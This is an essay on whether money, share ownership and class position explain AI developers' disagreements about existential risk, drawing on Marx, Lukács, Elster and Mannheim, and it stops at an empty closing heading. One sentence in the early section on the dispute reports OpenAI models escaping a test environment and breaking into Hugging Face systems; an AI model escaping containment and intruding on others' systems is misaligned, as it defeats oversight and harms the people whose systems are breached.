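# Whether financial stake and ownership explain disagreement about AI risk among developers

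## The claim that money explains views of AI risk

People who develop artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, which researchers call existential risk. Many of them also stand to become very rich from AI. Observers on all sides have concluded that the money explains the developers' views, but they disagree about how. Some accuse developers of playing the danger down because public fear and new rules would hurt the business. Others accuse them of playing it up, because technology powerful enough to kill everyone may attract investors and because frightened governments may write rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow.

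In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) argued against those who play down AI risk. He wrote that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development find it very hard to "accept that the product they are helping to develop is possibly unsafe". He called this an obvious conflict of interest, meaning that personal gain may bias a judgement others trust them to make, and he thought any ethics panel would flag it.

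In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the opposite charge. He said that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending public rules to suit the firms they should restrain. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* pointed out that Sacks is himself a venture capitalist, so readers could direct the same suspicion at him. The charge also comes from the left. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the socialist writer Richard Seymour took the insiders' warnings to mean that their own work "is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment".

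In September 2026, people who warn about AI risk and people who dismiss it were both accused of self-interest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies present systems, answered that people like Huang "have a large financial interest in not slowing down the progress of AI". NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reported that remark and also the investor Michael Burry's suspicion that the companies were talking up the power of their AI to raise their valuations before selling shares. In an interview reported in Financial Express' *Scaring people is unnecessary*, Huang voiced his own suspicion that the developers calling for a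 slowdown want relief from existing laws, and said he did not believe they were asking for more laws.

### What the dispute is about, and who holds what

The worry is about AI systems more capable than people. Nobody knows how to write down everything humans want in a form a machine will reliably follow, and a very capable system with somewhat different goals might come to treat people as an obstacle. Those who dismiss the worry think such systems are distant or impossible, or expect engineers to keep them under control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence of a sort, but the two sides disagree partly over how much such an episode shows about the risk of extinction.

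A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is the probability that a person assigns to such a disaster. Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 to 20 per cent but called this more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Huang's figure was zero, though for a narrower event, the end of the world by 2030. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) pointed out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that researchers concerned with present harms also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Here the word means only extinction or its equivalent.

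An economic stake is anything of money value that a person stands to gain or lose with an AI company or the industry, including salaries, grants and contracts. Equity is the part of that stake that consists of shares or rights to receive them. Founders have shares from the beginning, investors buy them, and technology companies commonly pay their staff partly in them. Employees own their promised shares only once they vest, usually in instalments over several years, so someone who resigns early loses the unvested shares. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion at its first public sale of shares, up from $965 billion in its previous funding round. At that valuation, a 0.01% holding would rise in value from about $97 million to $200 million.

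Ownership can also mean control, which is separate from financial stake. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most stockholder matters and no right to any money. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold shares that have monetary value but no vote. A founder's financial stake therefore has to be measured by their ordinary shares, without counting the votes.

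### Belief, statement and conduct

The accusations shift between what a person believes, what the person says, and what the person or the company does. Yampolskiy's own examples mix the first two. He recalled that tobacco companies called cigarettes safe for years, and that oil companies denied a link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better". He then cited Upton Sinclair's remark that a man will hardly understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. In Yampolskiy's account, the oil companies knew the truth and denied it, while Sinclair's man doesn't know it, so only Sinclair's remark describes money changing a belief.

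Hinton has made both kinds of accusation. He argued that financial interest lay behind a claim Huang made about the risk. He later said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of Meta, xAI and OpenAI, "understand the risks" but would rather have the money, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather Of AI' Accuses Altman, Musk And Zuckerberg Of Ignoring Risks*. If he is right about those three, their financial stake explains their conduct but has not changed their beliefs about the risk.

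Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, which suggests that a job can keep people from speaking openly. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade there, according to TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*. But Hinton also said that he had only recently changed his mind about what these systems can do. An employee who stays silent may be hiding a concern or may not have one yet, and outsiders can't tell which.

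Developers' motives are also hard to infer from their conduct. Anthropic warns about advanced AI and builds it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that its leaders justify this by saying a company cannot lead on safety without making advanced models itself. Someone who finds AI terrifying and thinks others will build it regardless could act on that reason, but someone who cares only about their shares could also use it as a justification.

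### Five routes from stake to stated view

If people with AI shares hold, or at least voice, different views from people without them, the difference could arise in at least five ways, and money changes someone's mind in only one of them.

The simplest explanation is strategic statement, in which a person says what serves their financial stake, whether or not they believe it. Sacks and Burry have this explanation in mind. If it is right, what a person says in public should differ from what they would say anonymously or to a friend.

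In motivated reasoning, a person's belief changes because they weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want, without intending to deceive anyone. The motive need not be financial. Yampolskiy quotes a suggestion by the risk researcher Seth Baum that some people resist the idea of superintelligence because it hurts their sense of self-worth. An engineer with no shares could feel that, and an engineer with shares could feel it more strongly than any worry about the share price.

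Selection means that people with certain beliefs choose certain jobs and investments, or employers choose them, without anyone's views having to change. If people who find the work reckless turn down job offers, those who accept will be less worried than outsiders, and they would have been just as unworried without shares. Selection can also fill a company with worried people. Bristow and colleagues list recruitment among the benefits companies get from talk of existential risk, because such talk makes the work sound important and prestigious.

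Sometimes a belief about AI risk leads to the financial stake. Anthropic's seven co-founders all worked at OpenAI and left, by their own account, to build a company that put safety first. Their worry led to a company whose shares have since become enormously valuable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that he was "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast", a belief that gives a person reason both to found an AI company and to warn about AI. Money may still influence such beliefs. Founders tell their story afterwards, and a belief they held before becoming rich may last longer because of their wealth.

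The remaining possibility is that some trait or experience causes both the stake and the view. Cheerful people may start more companies and also expect fewer catastrophes. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, attributed the main difference between himself and Hinton to temperament, calling Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more of an optimist. Training may be another common cause. Bristow and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between researchers of present harms and researchers of future ones to separate academic disciplines, and perhaps to differences in background and privilege. Bengio was also the only one of the three Turing winners who never took a job with a technology giant, yet he described himself as "pretty much aligned" with the concerns of Hinton, who had spent ten years at one. Two people are very weak evidence, but their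 agreement is not what we would expect if employers determined opinion.

### An explanation that fits either answer

An interest explanation is the claim that someone holds a belief because it serves their economic or social position. The version people usually use against one another has a serious defect, because it fits alarm and reassurance equally well and so predicts neither. Critics say that Huang denies there is any danger because his company sells AI chips, and that Amodei warns of grave danger because his company sells AI models. If the two men held each other's opinions, critics could still attribute each man's opinion to his wish to sell his product.

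People who warn about AI risk can also be accused of having a financial motive. Safety researchers depend on salaries and grants that would end if everyone stopped worrying. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points to the podcast appearances, book deals and lobbying jobs open to those who denounce AI companies, and adds that this does not invalidate their warnings. Almost everyone who knows the subject well has a stake in it, so having a stake cannot by itself explain why they disagree.

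The same document can attract both charges. News reports on Anthropic's registration statement emphasized how much of it was about danger, including "existential risks". Mowshowitz (2026) read the same text in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found the company "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

One reply is that a warning can be honest and still sell. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Serazio (2026) grants that the risks can be real but calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". That may well be true, but what the warnings do for the companies doesn't show why anyone makes them. Bristow and colleagues observe that well-meaning academics and campaigners may unintentionally advance corporate interests when they talk about existential risk, and no one would say that those people hold their views because Anthropic profits.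 A critic who claims that someone holds a belief because it benefits him has to show that one of the routes was at work, as well as that he benefits.

A better reply is that different stakes give companies different interests. A chipmaker loses from almost any slowdown, while a leading developer might gain from costly licences that keep newcomers out but lose from a halt that stops everyone. This version of the claim is sensible and testable, but the direction of the interest is hard to establish even for one company, because the effect of alarm on its share price is uncertain. Talk of extinction may attract capital. It may also lead to pauses in data centre construction when companies need growth to justify their valuations, so Big Technology judged that the warnings, if they were marketing, were "a massive failure". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback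 from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic's own filing lists the danger that a serious incident at any developer could set off a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Companies list all kinds of possible misfortunes in such filings, so the passage is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives expect, but it is enough reason not to assume that fear is good for business.

To be testable, the claim that money explains views of AI risk must specify four things before anyone looks at the answers: whose stake is meant (the founder's, the employee's, the investor's or the company's), how large it is relative to what else that person owns and could earn elsewhere, which belief it changes, and in which direction. The belief needs specifying because Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent and Huang's zero by 2030 are answers to different questions, and one person could consistently give both. Money might also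 leave a high risk estimate unchanged and affect a related belief, such as the belief that one's own company is the safest developer of AI. The prediction "Employees who receive shares worth several years' salary will, a year later, privately give lower risk estimates than similar colleagues who received cash" meets all four conditions, and a survey could show it to be false.

The predictions below are about one person whose financial stake changes while everything else stays the same. The "convenient" view is whichever view the critic named in advance as good for that stake.

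| Route | Stake gained | Stake lost through outside events | Stake given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic statement | Public statements move to the convenient view; the private estimate stays put | Public statements soon return to the private estimate | As with a loss, unless the person still needs the company's goodwill |
| Motivated reasoning | Private estimate and public statements both drift towards the convenient view | Both drift back, perhaps slowly and only part of the way | Both drift back, though a person able to give the stake up may have felt little pull |
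| Selection | No change; the person held the view before taking the job or buying the shares | No change | Any change of mind comes before the gift, and none follows it |
| Belief leading to the stake | No change; the conviction that AI is momentous came first | No change; the person may look for a new stake | No change; the person may go on working on AI without the money |
| Common cause | No change; temperament or training produced both the stake and the view | No change | No change, unless whatever lay behind both has itself changed |

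A loss that the holder did not cause, such as a fall in the market, is the most informative of these events. If holders' private estimates of AI risk change afterward, that supports motivated reasoning over selection, founding beliefs and common causes, provided that the fall did not itself convey new information about how capable or dangerous AI is. Distinguishing among the last three explanations requires records of what people thought before they had any stake, and some measure of their temperament and training. A gift is the hardest event to interpret because the giver chose it. Someone may give away a company's shares within weeks of deciding that the company is dangerous, in which case the change of view caused the change in financial position.

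## Marx and his successors on class position and belief

Karl Marx and his followers argued that economic position shapes belief. Their account is broader than the suspicion that people believe whatever pays them, since Marx wrote about classes rather than individuals and expected many of the people he described to be sincere. He also made a separate argument about competition, which hardly depends on what anyone believes. That argument is the stronger one for AI companies, because it holds even if every developer judges the danger correctly.

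### How class position is supposed to reach belief

For Marxists, class means position in production rather than income or social rank. Capitalists own the factories, machines and raw materials and hire people to work with them. Workers own little except their ability to work, which they sell for a wage. The Hungarian philosopher Lukács (1920) pointed out in *Class Consciousness* that Marx's chief work breaks off just as he is about to define class, and that his followers have had to piece together a definition from scattered remarks.

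The idea that class position shapes belief comes from Marx, in *The German Ideology*, a manuscript he wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1845–46. "The ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas," he wrote. Part of his reason was that whoever owns the means of producing goods also controls the means of "mental production", which today would include newspapers, research budgets and university posts. This control explains which ideas circulate, even if owning capital doesn't change what any capitalist believes.

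Marx divided the ruling class into thinkers, who make a living by perfecting the class's illusions about itself, and active members, who run things and have less time to form such illusions. The two groups may quarrel, even bitterly, but he expected the quarrel to end as soon as anything endangered the class as a whole.

Marx also thought that a class seeking power has to present its own interest as everybody's. He did not regard this as simple fraud, remarking in a marginal note that the illusion of common interests is true at the beginning, because a rising class does share everyone else's interest in getting rid of the old rulers. People may go on believing it long after it has stopped being true. He traced the illusions of lawyers and politicians to "their practical position in life, their job, and the division of labour". Someone who spends every working day on contracts may come to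 think of society as a set of contracts, whether or not they have made him rich.

Marx gave the best-known statement of the idea in his 1859 Preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He wrote that people enter into relations of production independent of their will, that these relations are the foundation of law and politics, and that people's social existence determines their consciousness. He added that we do not judge an individual "by what he thinks about himself" and should not judge an age that way either. Taken literally, this would mean that a founder's account of why he started an AI company should be given no weight, even if it is sincere. Yet at the end of the same Preface, Marx described his own views as the result of conscientious research over many years and contrasted them with the "interested prejudices of the ruling classes". The sociologist Karl Mannheim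 later applied the same method to the Marxists themselves.

In *From a Letter To Joseph Bloch* (1890), Engels protested that he and Marx had only ever called production the *ultimately* determining element in history. He wrote that anyone who made it the only one turned the theory into a "meaningless, abstract and absurd phrase". His correction makes the theory more believable but also harder to test. A developer whose opinion runs against his interest no longer counts as evidence against the theory, because politics, law or some other influence may have shaped that opinion.

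### Why the believer does not notice

*Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter of July 1893, describes ideology as something a thinker does consciously but with a "false consciousness", unaware of his real motives. If he knew them, Engels wrote, the process would not be ideological. This definition excludes lying, so it does not cover Geoffrey Hinton's charge that Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understand the risks but would rather have the money.

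Engels argued that thinkers fail to notice influences from outside thought because they work entirely with their predecessors' ideas, which they improve or refute. Luther "overcomes" Catholicism, Hegel "overcomes" Kant, and both episodes look like events in the history of theology or philosophy. Engels's best example is free trade. Economists regarded Adam Smith's victory over protectionism as the discovery of something that had always been true, but Engels thought it reflected a changed economy. If the economists were right, he joked, Richard the Lionheart could have spared everyone five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade.

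This could happen among AI researchers. Those who dismiss the risk of extinction usually cite a technical argument about how machines learn, made in reply to someone else's, so they see their opinion as a position in a scientific debate. If owning shares has made one argument look slightly better to them than it is, they will not discover this by reading more papers. The same is true of researchers whose careers depend on the risk being large.

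Engels also admitted to Mehring that he and Marx had concentrated on tracing ideas back to economic facts and had neglected "the ways and means by which these notions, etc., come about". He meant this as a note for future work, but he was also conceding that neither of them had explained in any detail how a person's class position shapes their beliefs.

Lukács gave a different explanation of why people do not notice. He wrote without the full text of *The German Ideology*, which Marx and Engels had abandoned and which was not published in full until 1932. In his view, the limits on what capitalists can understand come from their situation and have nothing to do with individual psychology. He argued that capitalists can understand individual problems clearly, but not problems that point beyond capitalism itself. For example, according to Lukács, capitalist economists could explain a great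 deal but could not accept a correct theory of economic crises, because that would mean looking at society from the standpoint of a class that wants to end capitalism.

Lukács defined class consciousness as the "appropriate and rational reactions" that an observer can impute to a typical position in production, meaning what people in that position would think if they fully grasped their situation and the interests that follow from it. He insisted that it is neither the sum nor the average of what members of the class actually think. A survey of AI researchers' opinions therefore could not refute his theory, nor would it support a critic who uses the theory to say what a particular researcher believes. Lukács later doubted his own account, writing that, as he had presented the matter, it would take a miracle for this imputed consciousness to turn into revolutionary practice.

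### Elster's objection and Cohen's defence

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster would say that showing optimism about AI is good for AI investors does not yet explain why anyone is optimistic. Such an argument is a functional explanation, which accounts for a thing by what it does for somebody or something. Biologists can say that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, since natural selection links the benefit back to its cause. Animals with better hearts left more descendants. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, published in the London Review of Books, Elster saw "nothing inherently absurd" in using functional explanations for societies too, provided that someone describes the mechanism by which the consequences sustain their cause. He complained that many social scientists identify a benefit without describing such a mechanism.

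In AI, one such mechanism could start with investors preferring founders who play down the risk. Those founders would get more money, hire more people, and promote colleagues who agree with them. After some years, optimists would outnumber worriers in the industry because optimism served investors. A researcher could check each of these links. If they all hold, the interest explanation is true of the industry, even if no optimist in it changed their mind for money.

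Elster kept the idea of ideology, which *Belief, Bias and Ideology* defines as a set of beliefs or values that we can explain through the position or the "non-cognitive" interest of some social group, meaning any interest other than getting at the truth. Position can shape belief separately from interest. An engineer who spends her days fixing a model's silly mistakes may find it hard to imagine the model endangering humanity, while a colleague on the same pay who spends his days catching models in deception may find it easy. Neither view need depend on owning shares. A critic who attributes a developer's view to shares is explaining it by interest, and has to rule out the possibility that the work itself was enough to produce it.

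The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He held that Marx's central claims explain why a thing occurs by the effect it would have if it occurred. He thought we can have good grounds for believing such an explanation before we know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin could already see that animals had useful features because the features were useful, and Darwin explained how that came about. Someone could make the same case about owners' beliefs. If owners in one industry after another sincerely held whichever view of their product's danger was good for business, it would be reasonable to conclude that they held it partly because it was useful.

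This is a fair point about evidence, and it would justify much ordinary suspicion. But it requires many cases and an independent way to tell which view is good for business. AI has only a few large companies, and critics can't agree whether alarm or reassurance is more profitable. Any link between ownership and optimism may also exist because optimists start companies, not because ownership makes people optimistic.

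Cohen largely stood by his reading of Marx but later came to agree with Elster that functional explanations of social change are indefensible, the philosopher Alan Ryan reported in *Can Marxism be rescued?* in the London Review of Books. Others have tried to save these explanations. Schwartz argued in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* that Elster's demand for mechanisms is a better basis for functional explanation than Cohen's appeal to laws. On this view, Marxists should accept the demand and look for the mechanisms, which seems right.

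The remaining dispute is mostly about whether explanations must be given in terms of individuals. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Elster wanted Marxists to stop talking about what capitalism "needs" and study how individuals choose when the outcome depends on one another's choices. The Marxist economist Mandel attacked the attempt to make Marx this kind of individualist in *How To Make No Sense of Marx* (1989). *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023), an essay in the socialist journal Spectre, still called the approach of Elster and Cohen's school dogmatic and reductionist. The dispute matters little for AI developers, because an accusation against Jensen Huang or Dario Amodei is already about an individual. Even someone who thinks Elster is wrong about classes can ask how either man's financial stake changed his mind.

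The British philosopher Michael Rosen raised a more basic doubt in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), questioning whether societies need ideology to persist. Marxists have often reasoned that unequal societies could not last unless the majority misunderstood its own interests, so some ideology must cause the misunderstanding. Rosen's alternative is that people may put up with an arrangement they know is bad, because anyone who resists alone will suffer for it and no one can count on others to join in. People often reason about AI as those Marxists did about society, arguing that nobody would build something they thought might kill everyone, so the builders must be deceiving themselves or lying about the risk. If Rosen is right, this does not follow, because the industry could go on even if most people in it understood the danger.

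### Competition without false belief

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx discussed employers who worked people, including children, into an early grave. He wrote that capital is moved by "the sight of the coming degradation and final depopulation of the human race" about as much as by the thought that the earth may one day fall into the sun. He thought capitalists could know of the danger and still carry on, as in every stock swindle, where everyone knows that the crash must come but each hopes that it will fall on his neighbour after he has got his own gold to safety. He attributed this conduct to competition rather than wickedness, since each capitalist, whatever his good or ill will, faces competition as an external force that he has to obey or go out of business.

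Marx gives his evidence in a footnote. In 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government for a law on the employment of children. They deplored the evils of the practice and said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. A few years later, the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn tried an agreement, shortening hours in their mills for a fixed period that ended around November 1871. The wealthier firms, which combined spinning with weaving, used the drop in production to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign.

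A company that builds what it calls a dangerous technology, and asks the government to restrain the whole industry, is in something like the potters' position. It may be sincere, but asking for regulation does not prove that. The small employers of Blackburn also wanted a legal limit, because larger rivals had exploited the voluntary one and were beating them. David Sacks, in his accusation against Anthropic, assumes instead that regulation protects large firms. Whether a rule favors large or small firms depends on what it requires.

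Companies can act recklessly even when their beliefs about risk are accurate. Suppose each of five companies would lose 2 units of value by stopping while the rest carry on. Each company that carries on adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that every company counts as a loss of 100. A company that stops alone gives up 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1, so it carries on. If all five had to stop together, each would give up at most 2 to avoid an expected loss of 5. All five therefore carry on, even though they agree that the risk is five per cent and would welcome a law that bound them all.

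Beliefs still matter in this example. If each company thought its own work added three points to the risk instead of one, it would stop without any law. A company that thinks disaster is likely whatever it does has less reason to stop, because stopping would achieve nothing. The decision therefore depends on how much difference a company thinks its own work makes, and a person could keep that estimate conveniently low while giving an alarming figure for the total risk.

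Extinction also differs from Marx's cases in who suffers. The mill owner's children did not work in the mill, and the swindler hoped to leave the market before the crash. A founder who thinks AI may kill everyone would expect to die too if it did. Marx's phrase *après moi le déluge* ("after me, the flood") describes people who expect to be gone before the flood arrives. Greed and competition are therefore a less complete explanation here than they were in Staffordshire. The explanation must also assume that one founder stopping alone would hardly reduce the danger, or that the founder cares much more about winning than about the danger.

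### What the account predicts for AI companies

If competition drives companies' conduct, rather than their leaders' beliefs, companies in similar competitive positions should behave similarly, however worried their leaders are. Replacing a calm chief executive with a frightened one should change little. Voluntary promises to slow down should fail when one company can gain by breaking them, while a law that binds every company should get more compliance, even from companies that would never have stopped alone. These predictions don't show whether anyone's risk estimate is honest or correct.

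On Lukács's account, owners see particular problems clearly, and need to, but cannot accept a conclusion that would end their own position. A high estimate of AI risk need not be such a conclusion. A founder can say that AI may well kill everyone and remain a founder, provided that the remedy leaves his company in business. He should find it hard to believe that nobody ought to own such a technology privately, or that his own company makes matters worse. So if Lukács is right, ownership should affect views about remedies more than estimates of p(doom). Anthropic's leaders argue that they must build advanced models in order to lead on safety, which fits this expectation, though someone who owns no shares could also find that argument convincing.

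Lukács also thought that a class fights better when it can act with a good conscience. This suggests that a company's staff might believe the company is especially virtuous because the belief is useful. But Elster warned against explanations like this, which cite a belief's benefit without showing how that benefit produces the belief.

Several other predictions are specific enough to fail:

- Marx expected the dispute between a class's thinkers and its active members to end when the class is in danger. Safety researchers and executives should therefore argue in ordinary times and close ranks against any proposal that threatens private ownership of AI. If safety researchers supported such a proposal against their employers, that would count against him.
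- He thought that altered circumstances dissolve illusions and that theoretical argument does not. Developers' views should then move little in response to papers and debates, and a good deal when their position changes.
- Lukács believed that false consciousness turns into what he called "mendacious" consciousness once opponents expose it. As public criticism of AI companies grows, the gap between what their leaders say in public and what they say in private ought to widen.

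Marxist writers on AI have written more about labour than about what developers believe. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff ask what becomes of capitalism if machines can do everything that workers do. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Matteo Pasquinelli argues that the design of AI comes from the organisation of human labour rather than from the brain. If he is right, researchers who think they are building a mind mistake something that came out of the workplace for pure science, much as Engels would have expected. But that mistake can't explain why developers disagree about the risk of extinction, because optimists and pessimists both tend to talk of building minds.

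### Researchers who are both workers and owners

Employees of AI companies do not fit Marx's division between workers and capitalists. A senior researcher is a worker in that she earns a salary, follows instructions, and can lose her job. She may also hold shares worth more than she could earn in a lifetime, but unlike Marx's capitalist, she has no say in running the company.

The closest parallel in Lukács to researchers who own shares is the petty bourgeoisie, the small traders and craftsmen between capitalists and workers. Borrowing from Marx, he described a class in which the interests of the other two blunt each other, and which imagines itself above their conflict and tries to turn it into harmony. One can see a resemblance in researchers who prefer making AI safe from inside the companies to closing them down. The comparison is loose, because Lukács's petty bourgeoisie was left over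 from an older economy, while these researchers work at the centre of the newest one. The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright later wrote of "contradictory" class locations, a term that fits their situation better, though we can't infer from it which way their beliefs will lean.

On some questions, her interests as a worker conflict with her interests as an owner. Suppose her salary is $500,000 a year and shares worth $2 million vest each year. If AI learns to do her job, she loses the salary, but the same advance may raise the value of her shares by far more. Extinction would harm both interests, because she would lose her salary, her shares and her life. Her class position therefore predicts her attitude to automation more clearly than it predicts her p(doom).

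Explaining beliefs by class risks explaining too much. According to *Reification of Consciousness*, a study of Lukács, the first essays he wrote for *History and Class Consciousness*, including "Class Consciousness", allow that workers may hold beliefs that contradict their genuine interest and act from the motives of the other class. A Marxist could then call a confident researcher either a worker with false consciousness or an owner who knows her interest. If she became alarmed and resigned, he could say that she had finally understood her position as a worker. Unless he decides in advance which class she belongs to, nothing she thinks could prove him wrong.

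Vesting offers a way to tell whether a developer's position on AI risk depends more on her reliance on her employer or on her ownership of shares. Unvested shares tie her to her employer much as a wage does, but more tightly. Once the shares vest, they no longer tie her, but they give her an owner's interest in the company until she sells. If reliance on the employer is what matters, she should speak more freely after vesting, even while she still holds every share. If ownership is what matters, vesting should change little, and her views should begin to shift only after she has sold. The vesting date is better to study than the sale because a schedule fixes it years ahead, whereas she chooses when to sell and may do so because she has already changed her mind.

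## Mannheim and the later sociology of knowledge

Marx's followers explained other people's beliefs by class position but usually exempted their own. Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist who had belonged to Lukács's circle in Budapest before moving to Germany, thought no one's beliefs should be exempt. His *Ideology and Utopia* (1929; enlarged English version 1936) did more than any other book to establish the sociology of knowledge, the study of how social position and group life shape what people take to be true. According to Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the question of objectivity* (2019), he wrote it partly against politicians who called their opponents ideologues but denied being ideologues themselves. More than 30 major papers responded to the book before Hitler came to power, including some by Max Horkheimer, Herbert Marcuse and Hannah Arendt.

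People who argue about AI risk often do what those politicians did. Mannheim's distinctions are useful because they separate several accusations that sound alike but need different evidence.

### Doubting a statement and doubting a way of thinking

In what Mannheim called the *particular* conception of ideology, a critic doubts some of an opponent's claims and supposes that the truth would go against the opponent's interest. The distortion may be a calculated lie, self-deception, or anything in between, so the conception covers both strategic statements and motivated reasoning. The critic assumes that both sides share standards of evidence and that evidence could in principle refute the opponent.

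Under Mannheim's *total* conception of ideology, an opponent's whole outlook is in question, including the concepts he thinks with, and is treated as an outgrowth of the life of his group. This analysis doesn't depend on attributing a motive to him. Mannheim claimed only that a social situation and a way of seeing correspond.

Mannheim wrote, for example, that bureaucrats generalize from their own experience and forget that smooth administration is only a part of politics. When they have to confront something irrational, they treat it as one of the "routine matters of state". An official gains nothing by this mistake, and changing his pay would not correct it. An engineer who has spent ten years removing faults from software may likewise see the danger of AI as a list of faults to remove. It may not occur to her that the subject also includes who should be allowed to build such systems.

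Mannheim also noticed that opponents can use one word for different things. In early nineteenth-century Germany, a conservative used "freedom" to mean the right of each estate to keep its privileges, while a liberal used it to mean the end of those privileges. Similarly, some researchers now use "safety" to mean keeping control of systems more capable than people, while others use it to mean preventing harm from systems already on sale. Two people who disagree about whether a company takes safety seriously may be judging it on different things.

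### The critic's position

Mannheim's second distinction concerns whose thought the critic examines. In the *special* form, critics treat only their opponents' ideas as products of social position and regard their own as true. The *general* form requires what Mannheim called "the courage" to examine every point of view this way, including one's own. Mannheim drew this distinction within the total conception, but it applies just as well to the particular one, so the two distinctions together give four kinds of accusation.

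| | Applied only to opponents (special) | Applied to everyone (general) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts a statement (particular) | "He says AI is safe because of his shares." | "All of us, including me, should ask what we gain by what we say about AI." |
| Doubts a way of thinking (total) | "People in Silicon Valley can see only engineering problems." | "Engineers, lawyers and campaigners each see the part of the problem that their work shows them, and so do I." |

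Almost every charge in the public dispute belongs in the top left cell, including Hinton's remark about Huang and Sacks's remark about Anthropic. The general form also covers academics whose reputations rest on a prediction about neural networks, critics with an audience to keep, and safety organizations that would lose their purpose if the danger turned out to be small. It doesn't imply that they are all equally biased, and it leaves open the factual question of what each of them stands to gain.

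In *A new concept of ideology* (1930), Horkheimer objected that Mannheim had taken an idea Marx used against metaphysics and turned it back to metaphysical purposes. A related complaint is that if all thought is ideological, calling a belief ideological is no longer an accusation. This is true, and it is a loss for political campaigners, but it helps researchers who want to find out whether money explains views of AI risk. Since calling a view ideological no longer settles the argument, they can start comparing people in different positions.

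### Ideology and utopia

The book's title contrasts two kinds of ideas that do not fit the society in which people hold them. Ideologies never achieve what they promise and leave the existing order in place, while utopias inspire conduct that breaks it up. Carte scoperte's *Karl Mannheim, The Utopian Mentality* (2015) cites Mannheim's example of Christian brotherly love in a society based on serfdom. A lord could sincerely believe in it, but nobody could live by it while some people owned the labour of others.

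A company's promise that AI will benefit all humanity might be an ideology in Mannheim's sense. The founders may mean it and work hard for it, but it may be impossible to keep while a few firms own the technology. A demand for a worldwide halt would then be the utopia. Mannheim warned that people who benefit from the existing order tend to call an idea utopian when it is impossible only within that order, so an executive who dismisses a halt as unrealistic may only be saying that it is unrealistic for companies like his.

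Mannheim's test for telling ideology from utopia is whether the idea is later realized. The test works only in retrospect, so it can't help anyone classify current views about AI risk.

### Does the theory refute itself?

Mannheim's theory that social position shapes all thought also applies to itself. Critics concluded that, if the theory is true, we have no more reason to believe it than to believe anything else.

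Mannheim answered by distinguishing relativism from what he called relationism. A relativist, as he used the word, takes propositions like 2 × 2 = 4 as the model of all knowledge, finds that historical and political knowledge depends on the position of the knower, and rejects it for that reason. A relationist gives up that model and accepts that some knowledge can only be formulated from a position. Such knowledge, "though not absolute, is knowledge none the less". Mannheim compared it to seeing an object. Two people standing in different places see the object differently, and each can work out why the other sees what he does, but nobody can see it except from some position.

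This reply defeats the simple form of the objection. The theory would refute itself only if a belief had to be false, or at least unjustified, whenever social position helped to produce it, and Mannheim denied that. *Ideology, Epistemology and Work* quotes Lukács's criticism that Mannheim's relationism differs from relativism only as a yellow devil differs from a green one. His criticism has some force, because Mannheim admitted that we still have to tell what is true from what is false within socially shaped knowledge. Mannheim advised preferring the perspective that takes in the most and proves the most fruitful, but everyone in the AI dispute would claim that for their own perspective.

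Relationism also suits some parts of the dispute much better than others. Whether the world ends by 2030 does not depend on anyone's social position, so someone who rules it out is either right or wrong. Position can have more influence on the comparisons people choose, such as whether they think of AI as another electricity or as a rival species. It also affects who they think should bear the burden of proof. A founder naturally asks critics to show that his product is dangerous, while a member of the public may ask him to show that it isn't.

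### Who could see the whole?

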